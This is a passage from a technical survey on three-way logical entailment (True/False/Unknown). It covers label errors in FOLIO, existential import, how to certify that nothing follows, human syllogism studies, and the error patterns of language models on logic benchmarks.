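The reviewers had to decide how much a reader may assume, and some of their decisions are debatable. One problem states that Robert Lewandowski is a striker, that strikers are soccer players, that he left Bayern Munich, and that a player who leaves a team no longer plays for it. The reviewers changed the published label for "Robert Lewandowski plays for Bayern Munich" from False to Unknown because no premise states that Bayern Munich is a team or that a soccer player is a player.

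Yet they changed "KO is a stock" from Unknown to True because a premise calls KO a mature stock, and they assumed that a mature stock is a stock. They also kept the label False for "Basque is a Romance language", although the proof needs the unstated fact that French and Basque are different languages, which they recorded as an extra premise. A stricter or more lenient reviewer could defend a different answer to each of these questions.

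Two readers can interpret an ambiguous sentence differently and reach different labels without adding any premise. One problem states that composers write music pieces and that Beethoven wrote Symphony No. 9. If the first sentence means that only composers write music, "Beethoven is a composer" is True, which was the published label. The reviewers instead took it to mean that every composer writes music, which makes the label Unknown because other people might write music too.

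"If" can cause the same problem. A reader who takes it to mean "if and only if" will sometimes answer False where the strict reading gives Unknown. Brunello and colleagues used the strict reading by default and flagged such sentences so that other researchers can choose differently. They read "either … or" to mean that both options can't be true.

Counts that depend on such choices are approximate. An earlier version of *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* reported wrong formulas in 39% of entries and ambiguity in 16.4%, but it reported the same share of wrong labels as the later version, 8.4%.

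### Repairing FOLIO with a theorem prover

Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, tried to automate most of the repair. The theorem prover Vampire computed a label from FOLIO's formulas. If that label differed from the published one, one language model diagnosed the translation error and another corrected the formulas. The program repeated this until the labels matched or it reached a limit and flagged the item for manual review.

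Of 203 validation items, 154 matched immediately and 10 matched after repair, leaving 39 for manual review. Ni and colleagues identified potential label errors in about 3 of the validation items (1.5%) and about 38 of the 1,001 training items (3.8%).

The manual audit found 17 wrong labels in nearly the same set of validation items. The automated method probably found fewer partly because it treats the published label as the target, so a wrong label can survive if the formulas contain a matching mistake. In the Lewandowski problem, the original formula omitted the words "player" and "team", so Z3 also returned False. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, found further annotation errors in FOLIO's training data. They point out that when a prover and a label disagree, a program cannot tell whether the translation or the label is wrong.

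Ni and colleagues then tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the cleaned validation set. It scored 73.9% when it reasoned step by step in English and 86.7% when it translated each problem into code for Z3. They report no scores on the original labels, so the effect of the repair is unknown. But if the repair changed only about 3 of the 203 labels, it moved each score by at most about 1.5 points.

### Does "all" imply "some"?

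Some labels depend on a convention that test designers may not state. Suppose the premise is "All unicorns are mammals" and the conclusion is "Some unicorns are mammals". Traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, assumes that a statement about all unicorns implies that unicorns exist. Under this assumption, called existential import, the conclusion is True.

In modern logic, the premise means "if anything is a unicorn, it is a mammal", or ∀x (Unicorn(x) → Mammal(x)). In a world without unicorns, the premise is true and the conclusion is false. In a world with one unicorn, which is a mammal, both are true. The premise therefore neither proves nor disproves the conclusion, so the label is Unknown. In everyday English, "all" only sometimes implies that the things described exist. "All my children are asleep" suggests that the speaker has children, but "All trespassers will be prosecuted"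 doesn't imply that there are any trespassers.

FOLIO uses first-order logic and so follows the modern convention, but one of its published labels did not. FOLIO labeled "A design by Max is evocative and dreamy" True, although the premises never establish that Max has designed anything. Brunello and colleagues changed the label to Unknown.

Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, tested which convention models follow. They used 9,600 syllogisms in 24 forms, in English and Chinese. Traditional logic accepts all 24 forms. Modern logic accepts 15 and rejects the other 9 unless a premise states that the things in question exist. The models judged whether each syllogism was valid, and Zang and colleagues scored the same answers by both conventions. These are the results for some of the models on English syllogisms about things that exist:

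| Model | Score by traditional logic | Score by modern logic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.1% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 64.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 100% |

A model that perfectly follows either the traditional or the modern convention scores 15 out of 24, or 62.5%, by the other. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, followed the modern convention perfectly, so it would lose 37.5 percentage points on a test with a traditional answer key.

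Larger models generally scored higher under modern logic, and Qwen3-8B's answers moved sharply toward modern logic when it reasoned at length before answering. The high scores under traditional logic are harder to interpret because all 24 forms are valid by that convention, so a model can score 100% by calling every form valid. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 100%.

A model's convention can also change with the subject. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.0% by modern logic on English syllogisms about things that exist, but only 64.0% on those about things that don't, although the prompt asked it to consider whether the terms were empty. A test designer can avoid the problem by stating the convention or adding a premise such as "There are unicorns".

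### What wrong labels do to scores

A perfect reasoner disagrees with every wrong label, so if the share of wrong labels is *e*, it scores 1 − *e*. With 17 wrong labels out of 202, it scores 185 out of 202, or 91.6%. With 1.5% wrong labels, it scores 98.5%.

A score above this ceiling does not indicate better reasoning. A model that scored 95% on the original 202 conclusions would have matched 192 labels, including at least 7 that were wrong. It might have made the same assumptions as the annotators or seen the answers during training.

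Wrong labels also distort the types of error that a model appears to make. Of the first 73 conclusions in the corrected data, 45 were originally labeled True or False, and the reviewers changed 7 of these to Unknown. Scored against the original labels, a model that agreed with every correction would have wrongly answered Unknown on 7 of those 45 items, or 16%. It would have wrongly answered True or False on only 1 of the 28 items originally labeled Unknown. These figures could make the model look too cautious.

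Wrong labels can distort a comparison between two models even more, because each one can shift the gap by two items. Suppose model A matches 188 of the 202 labels and model B matches 183. If A matched three wrong labels on which B gave the correct answer, correcting them would leave A with 185 and B with 186. Seventeen wrong labels could shift the gap by up to 34 items, or about 17 percentage points. The actual shift is usually much smaller because both models will give the same answer to many of the mislabeled items.

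By this measure, the 3 wrong labels that Ni and colleagues identified could account for at most 6 items of the 26-item gap they found between their two methods. Label errors could, however, explain a gap of a couple of points between two strong models.

Chance can produce a small gap between two models' scores even when every label is correct. Suppose the models differ on 12 of the 202 items, with A right on 8 of them and B right on 4. A leads by 2 points, but 12 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 39% of the time. Only items that exactly one model gets right contribute to the gap, so rechecking those 12 labels by hand would show whether wrong labels account for A's lead, but testing whether chance accounts for it would take more questions.

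## What it takes to show that nothing follows

Someone rechecking labels by hand can confirm True with one proof of the conclusion, or False with one proof of its negation. Failing to find either proof is not enough to confirm Unknown, because a longer search might still find one. The checker has to either show that neither proof exists or describe two situations that fit the premises, one in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false.

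### Two situations as a certificate

For "Ben may enter the lab", situations with two people and four properties are enough:

| | Engineer | Badge | Guest pass | May enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, in both situations | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ben, in the situation without a pass | no | no | no | no |
| Ben, in the situation with a pass | no | no | yes | yes |

In both situations, Ana is the only engineer and she has a badge, so every engineer has one. Ben has no badge in either. Everyone with a badge or a guest pass may enter, including Ben when he has a pass. All four premises therefore hold in both situations, but Ben may enter in only one. The pair is a certificate for Unknown, meaning evidence that anyone can check without repeating the search that produced it.

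Aristotle already used such pairs to show that two premises yield no conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic* explains. He gave two sets of terms that both make the premises true. For example, some white things are animals, and some horses are white. All horses are animals, so premises of this form cannot prove that no horses are animals or that some are not. If "stones" replaces "horses", the premises are still true, but no stone is an animal, so premises of this form cannot prove "all" or "some" either.

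Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, define an undetermined statement in the same way. They then divide the number of situations in which the premises and the statement are all true by the number in which the premises are true. With only Ana and Ben and the four properties above, six situations fit the badge premises. Ana may enter in all six, Ben is an engineer in none, and Ben may enter in four. The share of 4/6 is not the probability that Ben may enter, because the six situations need not be equally likely in real life.

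The share of situations in which a statement is true affects how hard a countermodel is to find. Mashkova and Hoehndorf give the example of a statement that is true in 999,000 of a million situations. The correct label is Unknown, but a solver that tried 100 of those situations at random would have about a 90% chance of missing every countermodel.

### Forward chaining

For simple if-then rules, a solver can use forward chaining. It starts from the stated facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the results to the facts, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. With the badge premises, round one adds that Ana has a badge, round two adds that she may enter, and round three adds nothing. Neither "Ben may enter" nor its negation is among the facts, so the solver returns Unknown.

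The process has to end, because two people and four properties allow only 16 simple facts, counting negated ones. It is also fast. William Dowling and Jean Gallier showed in 1984 that rules of this kind, without variables, can be applied in time proportional to the length of the problem.

For the badge premises, the finished list also gives a countermodel. If the facts on the list are true and all other positive facts are false, we get the situation in which Ben has no pass.

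A finished list rules out only the proofs that forward chaining can build. Forward chaining cannot reason backwards from Ben's missing badge, so it would return Unknown for "Ben is an engineer", which is also the answer under ProofWriter's definition. It also could not use the premise that Cara has a badge or a guest pass, because an "or" statement does not establish either half as a fact.

Tafjord and colleagues trained a language model to do the chaining itself. The model writes one new fact, a program adds it to the premises, and the cycle repeats until the model writes "None". For a set of premises with three consequences, the training data contain one example for each consequence and a fourth example in which all three have been added and the correct output is "None". The model therefore also predicts when to stop. If it writes "None" too early, it can produce a false Unknown that looks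 just like the result of a finished search.

### Satisfiability checks

Propositional logic combines whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and has no "every" or "some". A set of statements is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its basic statements makes them all true. A solver can find the label by running two satisfiability checks, one on the premises together with H and one on the premises together with ¬H:

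| Premises with H | Premises with ¬H | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | True |
| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | False |
| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Unknown |
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | None, because the premises are inconsistent |

Adding "Cara may not enter" to the premises implies that she has neither a badge nor a guest pass, which contradicts the premise that she has one or the other. That check finds no consistent assignment, so "Cara may enter" is True. When the checks for a statement and its negation each find an assignment, the two assignments together prove that the answer is Unknown.

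The certificate is always short, while the proof for a True item may be very long. Suppose that each of 11 engineers uses at least one of 10 lockers. The conclusion that two engineers share a locker is True, as anyone can see by counting. Propositional logic has no arithmetic, so the problem is built from 110 basic statements, such as "engineer 1 uses locker 1". Many automatic provers rely on a proof method called resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof for this family of problems grows exponentially with the number of lockers.

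Other proof methods give short proofs for the lockers. No one knows whether any method has short proofs for every True item. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that such a method exists only if NP equals co-NP, two classes of problems that most researchers believe are different.

With an eleventh locker, the conclusion becomes Unknown, and the certificate is one sentence long: everyone could have a separate locker, or everyone could use locker 1.

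Finding the certificate can still be hard. Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a solution is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Recognizing open items is just as hard. With no premises, any formula F, and a letter p that does not appear in F, the statement "F and p" can always be false, because p can be false. It can be true exactly when F is satisfiable, so it is Unknown exactly when F is satisfiable.

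### Bounded model search

The search for a countermodel still has a limit when statements use "every" and "some", provided each property applies to one thing at a time, as in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. With *k* properties, there are 2^*k* kinds of individual. The badge premises use four properties, so there are 16 kinds, such as "engineer with a badge and no guest pass who may enter". The truth of a statement depends only on which kinds exist and which kind each named person belongs to. Duplicates of the same kind make no difference, so if a countermodel exists, there is one with at most 2^*k* individuals.

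Leopold Löwenheim proved in 1915 that this logic is decidable, meaning that a procedure can always find the answer in a finite, though possibly enormous, number of steps. Harry Lewis showed in 1980 that no method can be fast on every problem of this kind.

The structure of a particular test can make the search much smaller. In Zheng and colleagues' algorithm, a set of rules with a depth and width of 20 uses 41 properties before any distractors, so an individual could have about 2.2 trillion combinations of properties. But each rule applies to one individual at a time, so a question about one named animal requires considering only situations that contain just that animal. The search then becomes a satisfiability check with 41 basic statements.

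### When the search may never end

Full first-order logic also has relations between things, such as "Dana manages Ben", and has no such limit. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every conclusion the premises entail has a finite proof. A program that works through all possible proofs, looking for one of H or of ¬H, will therefore eventually stop on any settled item, but it will run forever on an open one because neither proof exists.

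Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no program can decide entailment for every problem in this logic. Therefore, no program can correctly recognize every open item. If one could, running it alongside the two proof searches would decide entailment, because one of the three would always stop.

Searching for countermodels of increasing size works for many open items, but some have only infinite countermodels. Suppose the premises are that each person has someone who outranks them, that nobody outranks themselves, and that if one person outranks a second person who outranks a third, the first outranks the third. In a finite company, following the ranks upwards would eventually lead back to someone already visited, who would then outrank themselves, so only an infinite company fits the premises. "Ben has a badge" is Unknown because the premises have nothing to do with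 badges, but a search through finite companies would never find a countermodel.

The difficulty of each label therefore depends on the logical fragment:

| Fragment | Evidence for True or False | Evidence for Unknown | Does a complete search always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple if-then rules | A chain of rules | A finished list with neither H nor ¬H | Yes |
| Propositional logic | A proof, possibly very long | Two truth assignments | Yes, but no known method is always fast |
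| One-place properties | A proof | Two situations of limited size | Yes, but no method can always be fast |
| Full first-order logic | A finite proof | Two situations, possibly infinite | No |

### Finished and unfinished searches

A solver may return Unknown because it has searched everything or because it stopped early. On ProofWriter's deepest test set, a solver that stopped after three rounds of forward chaining would get all of the roughly 8,000 open items right, as would one that finished the search. It would also get the 8,000 settled items with depths of 0 to 3 right, for 80% overall. It would wrongly return Unknown on the other 4,000 items, and only those errors would show that it had stopped early.

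High accuracy on items whose answer is Unknown is therefore weak evidence of a complete search unless the solver also does well on True and False items that need equally long proofs. A model may also default to Unknown rather than choose True or False.

A test can get better evidence for an "Unknown" answer by asking for two situations that fit the premises, one where the statement is true and one where it is false, as well as the label. If the situations are small, a program can quickly check them against the premises. If a model answers only "Unknown", a proof checker has nothing to check, in training or in testing.

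### How often people miss it

Psychologists have studied this problem for decades using syllogisms. Each premise has the form "all", "some", "no" or "some are not", which gives 64 possible pairs of premises. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) explain in *Theories of the Syllogism* that 27 of these pairs yield a definite conclusion about the two terms that the premises do not link directly, provided that things of all three kinds exist. For the other 37, the correct answer is "nothing follows", or "no valid conclusion".

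In *When Does a Reasoner Respond*, Ragni, Dames and colleagues (2019) gave all 64 pairs to people recruited online, who chose among eight conclusions and "nothing follows". They excluded people who did no better than guessing, which left 139 participants.

| | Pairs with a conclusion (27) | Pairs without one (37) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 42.1% | 36.5% |
| "Nothing follows" answers | 16.9% | 36.5% |

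"Nothing follows" was correct for 58% of the pairs, but participants chose it only 29% of the time, and eight never chose it. When nothing followed, participants drew an unsupported conclusion almost two-thirds of the time.

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird describe an experiment that comes even closer to a three-way test. Keith Stenning and Richard Cox gave people one premise, such as "All of the A are B", and asked whether another statement was definitely true, definitely false, or possibly either. For "All of the B are A", the correct answer is "possibly either". The largest group of participants was "rash", giving a definite answer when the premise left the matter open (an unsupported verdict). Others were "hesitant", answering "possibly" when the premise settled the matter (a false Unknown).

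### Do people fail to look for countermodels?

According to the theory of mental models, which Johnson-Laird developed, people imagine one situation that fits the premises and read a conclusion off it. They get the answer wrong if they don't then look for a countermodel. Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, illustrate this with mReasoner, a program based on the theory. Given "Some artists are bakers" and "Some bakers are chemists", the program imagines three people:

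- an artist who is also a baker and a chemist
- an artist who is also a baker
- an artist

In this situation, some artists are chemists, and a reasoner who stops here will give that as the conclusion. If the program keeps searching, it splits the person with all three roles into an artist who bakes and a chemist who bakes. Both premises are still true, but no artist has to be a chemist, so the program changes its answer to "nothing follows".

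People can find countermodels. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird describe a problem in which more than half the people in a room speak English and more than half speak Spanish. Asked whether it follows that more than half speak both, people tend to answer correctly that it doesn't. They draw, for example, ten people, with six speaking each language and only two speaking both. But Khemlani and Johnson-Laird concede that, contrary to the original theory, people don't routinely search for countermodels.

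People's beliefs may affect how hard they look for a countermodel. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* cites an experiment in which people accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. Mental-model theorists explain this result by proposing that people search harder for a countermodel when a conclusion seems absurd.

Rival theories explain "nothing follows" without any such search:

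- Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford propose that people use rules of thumb based on probability. They choose a conclusion of the same type as the less informative premise, and their confidence depends on the more informative one. "All" is very informative and "some" much less so. Two "some" premises therefore leave people with little confidence, and they tend to answer "nothing follows", which is correct.
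- Lance Rips proposes that people try to build a proof from rules of inference and may answer "nothing follows" when they fail. The theory gives them no guaranteed way to establish that no proof exists.
- Thad Polk and Allen Newell wrote a program that rereads the premises to extract more information and gives up if it still cannot connect the terms. The version that extracts the least answers "nothing follows" for 52 of the 64 pairs, and the version that extracts the most does so for 8. None of the versions looks for countermodels.
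- Stenning and his colleagues suggest that many people take the task as cooperative and try to work out which situation the author had in mind.

Achourioti, Fugard and Stenning (2014), in *The empirical study of norms is just what we are missing*, describe a task designed to remove that cooperative reading. An untrustworthy character called Harry-the-Snake offers bets on conclusions at a fairground. Participants who think a conclusion doesn't follow should bet against him, and must then construct a countermodel. Because they have to justify the bet, a lucky guess is also easier to detect.

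Response times count against a simple version of the search account, which predicts that people take longer to answer "nothing follows" because they must first search through the possibilities. Ragni and colleagues found no such delay for pairs where nothing follows. People took 16.4 seconds on average to answer correctly and 16.6 seconds to give a wrong conclusion. For pairs where something does follow, people took 20.2 seconds when they wrongly answered "nothing follows", compared with 16.6 seconds for other answers. This delay counts against the idea that they were quitting early.

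Participants answered "nothing follows" more often as the experiment went on, whether or not it was correct, so practice didn't make them more logical. Ragni and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant at first because the answer feels like giving up, and that later the reluctance fades or they get tired.

More recent evidence gives the countermodel account some support. In *Reasoning beyond clicks*, a study of reasoning with "if", people explained their answers by citing counterexamples more often than probabilities. But people's explanations don't necessarily show how they reached their answers. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird compared 12 theories of syllogistic reasoning and concluded that none, including mental models, was adequate.

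### Comparisons with language models

Older language models answered "nothing follows" even less often than people do. Eisape and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2 models on the 64 kinds of premise pair, with 30 sets of words for each. On the 27 pairs that yield a conclusion, the best model scored about 75%, well above the human average. On the other 37, the models scored close to 0%. This was partly because the prompt told them to think step by step; they could produce "nothing follows" under a different method of eliciting answers.

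Eisape and colleagues also found that the larger models' answers looked more like mReasoner's when it searches often for countermodels. But they made this comparison only on the 27 pairs with a conclusion, so it doesn't show that the models could use a countermodel to establish that nothing follows.

By 2024, the gap had narrowed. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (2024) reports 32.5% accuracy on pairs without a conclusion for the best model tested, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, compared with about 41% for people in earlier experiments. Training models to follow instructions improved their accuracy on these pairs but lowered it on pairs with a conclusion. This could mean that the models had become more likely to answer "nothing follows" without getting better at recognizing when it was true.

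Current models do far better on open items. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, so it got more than 95% of the open items right even if all its errors were on them. The settled items need equally long chains of rules, so a solver that routinely stopped early could not have scored so high. The model could still have used other shortcuts, such as guessing the label from the form of the conclusion.

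## The wrong labels models give and the shortcuts behind them

Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 28 of the 2,880 items in QMFOLBench wrong, too few to reveal much about how it reasons. Weaker models got hundreds wrong, and the wrong labels they gave help show how they reason. A model that stops reasoning too early will answer Unknown when the premises settle the question, while one that jumps to conclusions will answer True or False when the premises don't support that answer. Two models with these opposite habits can have the same accuracy.

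### Reading a table of labels

Zheng and colleagues report how often each model gave each label. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode switched off:

| Correct label | Answered True | Answered False | Answered Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 77.1% | 0.2% | 22.7% |
| False | 0.4% | 11.9% | 87.7% |
| Unknown | 7.6% | 0.4% | 92.0% |

Each row covers the 960 items that share a correct label, so its percentages add up to 100%. The diagonal from top left to bottom right contains the correct answers. The two cells directly above the 92.0% cell are false Unknowns, and the two cells to its left are unsupported verdicts. The other two error cells, 0.2% and 0.4%, are reversals of True and False.

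The model's 92.0% accuracy on open items is misleading because it also answered Unknown on 87.7% of the False items, so it barely distinguished refuted conclusions from open ones. Only 45% of its roughly 1,940 Unknown answers were right, compared with 95% of its roughly 120 False answers.

The gap between the True and False rows is odd, because a False item's conclusion is the negation of one that would be True. A proof that no animal with webbed feet and no stripes builds nests also disproves "there is an animal with webbed feet and no stripes that builds nests". Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 77.1% of the True items right and 11.9% of the False ones, so proof length can't explain most of its failures on False items. Either it rarely tried to disprove a conclusion, or it reached many of its True answers without a proof.

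*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) reports an even starker result from a simpler two-label test. Models had to say whether a set of "either … or" constraints could all hold together and, if so, give values that satisfied them. On one family of satisfiable sets with 10 constraints, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama gave the correct label every time, but its values worked in only 1.7% of cases. On impossible sets of the same size, it was right only 1.7% of the time because it called nearly every set satisfiable.

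The main errors of all eight configurations on QMFOLBench were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | True items called Unknown | False items called Unknown | Open items called True | Open items called False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 97.4% | 0.6% | 5.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2% | 1.9% | 13.0% | 7.0% | 0.9% |
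| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking mode | 90.9% | 0.6% | 4.5% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0% | 1.9% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no thinking | 76.2% | 12.6% | 25.4% | 11.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.5% | 22.2% | 27.1% | 14.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60.3% | 22.7% | 87.7% | 7.6% | 0.4% |

The newest of these models date from early 2026. Differences of a point or two may be due to chance, since each model answered each item once.

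Even at high reasoning effort, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered Unknown on 30.0% of the False items, and it answered True or False on 25.4% of the items where the correct answer was Unknown. If it were more willing to answer True or False, it would avoid some of the first kind of error but probably make more of the second, so its errors don't come simply from too much or too little caution.

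### What each shortcut predicts

The examples below use the badge premises: every engineer has a badge, anyone with a badge or a guest pass may enter the lab, Ana is an engineer, and Ben has no badge. The second row adds the premise that Cara has a badge.

| Shortcut | Example | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the unproved as false | No premise lets Ben in, so "Ben may enter" is False | Open items called False, and True items called False when the model misses the proof |
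| Reverse a conditional | Engineers have badges and so does Cara, so "Cara is an engineer" is True | Open items called True, or False if "not" is involved |
| Match words | "Ben", "badge" and "guest pass" all appear in the premises, so "Ben has a badge or a guest pass" is True | Near misses called True |
| Use real-world knowledge | Labs turn strangers away, so "Ben may enter" is False | Open items called True if the conclusion is believable and False if it isn't |
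| Stop the search early | No single premise connects engineers with the lab, so "Ana may enter" is Unknown | Settled items called Unknown, more often when the proof is long |
| Use a statistical cue | Most problems with this many rules are True, so this one is | Errors wherever the cue points to the wrong label |

### Treating the unproved as false

A model that always used this shortcut would never answer Unknown. All eight configurations gave that answer on at least 67.2% of the open items, with Qwen3-32B the lowest. But Qwen3-32B, Claude and both versions of DeepSeek labeled between 10.7% and 18.4% of open items False, so they might have used the shortcut some of the time.

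The True items can be used to test whether a model counts unproved statements as false, because a model that does so will answer False when it misses a proof. Claude got 19 True items wrong, answering Unknown on 18 and False on one. DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking missed far more, answering Unknown about three times as often as False. So these models usually answered Unknown when they failed to find a proof, and most of their False answers on open items probably had a cause other than counting unproved statements as false.

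One possible reason models answer False when the correct label is Unknown is that they misread the question. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a conclusion follows from its premises, with "yes", "no" and "undetermined" as the options. If the premise is that it is raining and the conclusion is that it is raining and cold, the correct answer is "no", because the conclusion doesn't follow. In a True/False/Unknown test, the same conclusion is Unknown. A model that answers "Does it follow?" instead of "Is it true?" will therefore label an Unknown item False, even without making the closed-world assumption that whatever can't be proved is false.

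### Reversed conditionals and matching words

In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) gave four older models 216 syllogisms. The models could choose a conclusion, its negation or "neither", and "neither" was correct for 108 syllogisms. In each of those 108, a model could reach a wrong answer by reversing a premise. For example, "All C are B" and "these A are B" would give "these A are C" if "all C are B" also meant "all B are C".

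Without worked examples, GPT-4 got every settled item right but only 44.4% of the open ones. Llama 3 70B got 21.3% of the open items right, and GPT-3.5 got 1.9%. Reversing conditionals would explain these scores, but a general reluctance to answer "neither" would explain them just as well. To tell the two apart, we would need to know which wrong option each model chose, because a model that reverses conditionals should choose the one that the reversed premise supports.

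When Abe and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score on open items rose to 94.4%. The examples covered all eight forms in the test, so GPT-4 may have reasoned better or just matched each new problem to an example of the same form. With the same examples, the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, fell from 31.5% to zero on open items.

QMFOLBench gives a rough upper limit on how often newer models reverse a rule. One of its two kinds of open item invites a reversal, and a model that reversed the rule would answer True. Claude answered True on 11.0% of all open items. If half of the open items are of this kind, Claude reversed the rule in at most about 22% of them, and it reached that figure only if reversal caused every True answer. The same calculation gives a limit of about 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

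Models trained on pairs of everyday sentences have long relied on word matching. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested such models on pairs like "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The models mostly answered that the second sentence follows from the first, although in the first sentence it is the actor who pays.

Distractors in logic tests provide a rough check on whether models rely on surface wording, because they reuse words from the premises that matter. Adding 20 distractors lowered Claude's accuracy on QMFOLBench from 85.9% to 76.6% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 97.2% to 87.9%. GPT-5.4 at high effort lost less than two points, and Gemini less than one. The filler test with Qwen3-32B suggests that length alone doesn't explain the drops. But distractors also add rules to try, so a solver that reasoned validly and ignored surface wording could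 lose accuracy too.

The direction of the new errors would help distinguish word matching from an overloaded search. Word matching should make models answer True when the correct label is Unknown, while an overloaded search should make them answer Unknown when the correct label is True or False. One example from Zheng and colleagues fits an overloaded search. The conclusion that no food served hot is sour is True because the premises imply that all food is perishable and that perishable food served hot isn't sour. Qwen3-32B got this right without distractors. With 15 distractors, it missed the proof that all food is perishable, decided that the premises didn't restrict non-perishable food, and answered Unknown. A sour, non-perishable food served hot would make the conclusion false, but the premises rule it out.

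### Real-world knowledge

QMFOLBench repeats the same logical structures across four topics, so differences in scores between topics can't come from the difficulty of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode scored 96.7% on items about university life and 77.9% on items about mathematics. It got 16.8% of the mathematics items wrong even though it solved the items with the same structure in the other three topics. The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at high effort each varied by at most 1.4 points between topics.

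In one mathematics item, the premise is that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the conclusion is that no natural number is a Mersenne number. DeepSeek added the definition of Mersenne numbers as numbers of the form 2ⁿ − 1, deduced that they are odd and so can't exist under the premise, and answered True. The answer key lists Unknown because no premise defines Mersenne numbers. The deduction is valid with the definition added, so DeepSeek's mistake was to add it.

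The error is also partly due to a flaw in the item. Zheng and colleagues told the language model that wrote the English to choose independent properties, but "is a multiple of 2" and "is a Mersenne number" are not independent. Some of DeepSeek's errors in mathematics may come from flaws like this one, though Gemini and GPT-5.4 mostly gave the intended answers on the same items.

Thinking raised DeepSeek's scores on both mathematics and university life, but it also widened the gap between them. The model scored 12.2 points lower on mathematics than on university life without thinking, and 18.8 points lower with it. Thinking may have given the model more chances to use outside knowledge.

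Knowledge can also interfere when a premise is hard to believe. Abe and colleagues sorted their syllogisms by whether the general premise agrees with common sense, which "All things that are made in the sweet restaurant are spicy" does not. Llama 3 70B got 60.6% right when the premise agreed with common sense and 40.9% when it didn't. GPT-4 got 74.2% and 68.2%, a difference of only four items. These scores combine all three answers, so they don't show whether unbelievable premises made the models less likely to answer "neither" when it was correct.

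Newer reasoning models, which learn to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, seem less easily swayed. Ozeki and colleagues tested models on arguments that are valid in standard logic but people tend to reject. One starts from the fact that 2 + 2 does not equal 5 and concludes that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. The four reasoning models they tested almost always accepted such arguments. A version of Qwen3 without the reasoning training rejected a different argument, from "recycling is required" to "recycling or incinerating at home is required", partly because burning plastic at home is harmful. But these arguments have only one premise each, and DeepSeek's mathematics results show that a reasoning model can still bring in outside knowledge during a longer problem.

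Unstated assumptions are harder to keep out when a test uses ordinary prose. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabeled clauses from real confidentiality agreements by strict entailment. One clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The hypothesis tested against it is that the recipient may not use the information for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which the clause doesn't establish, so the label is neutral, the paper's term for Unknown.

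Claude Sonnet 4.6 made very different errors on these contracts than on QMFOLBench:

| Share of all items | QMFOLBench | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| False Unknowns | 10.6% | 3.0% |
| Unsupported verdicts | 8.5% | 30.8% |

A model's errors on one test therefore don't show that it is cautious or rash in general. On the contracts, many of the unsupported verdicts may come from the model reading the text as a lawyer would. People also found it hard to tell whether a clause entailed a statement or left it open. Wang and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about this distinction.

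### Stopping the search early

If early stopping causes false Unknowns, letting a model reason longer should reduce them. With reasoning on, the share of False items that GPT-5.4 called Unknown fell from 87.7% to 5.7%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it fell from 25.4% to 4.5%, and the share of True items called Unknown fell from 12.6% to 0.6%. But DeepSeek called nearly as many open items False as before (10.7%, down from 11.8%). Too little searching can therefore explain most of its false Unknowns, but not its False answers on open items. The comparison is imperfect because a reasoning mode may change more than the length of the search.

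A solver can also stop early by trying to prove only the conclusion and not its negation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Semiotic logical hexagon theory for LLM logical reasoning*, built a system in which a language model attempts both proofs and then compares the results. They then removed the attempt to prove the negation. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the language model, this changed accuracy as follows:

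| Benchmark | Labels | Both proofs attempted | Negation not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Three | 87.7% | 62.3% |
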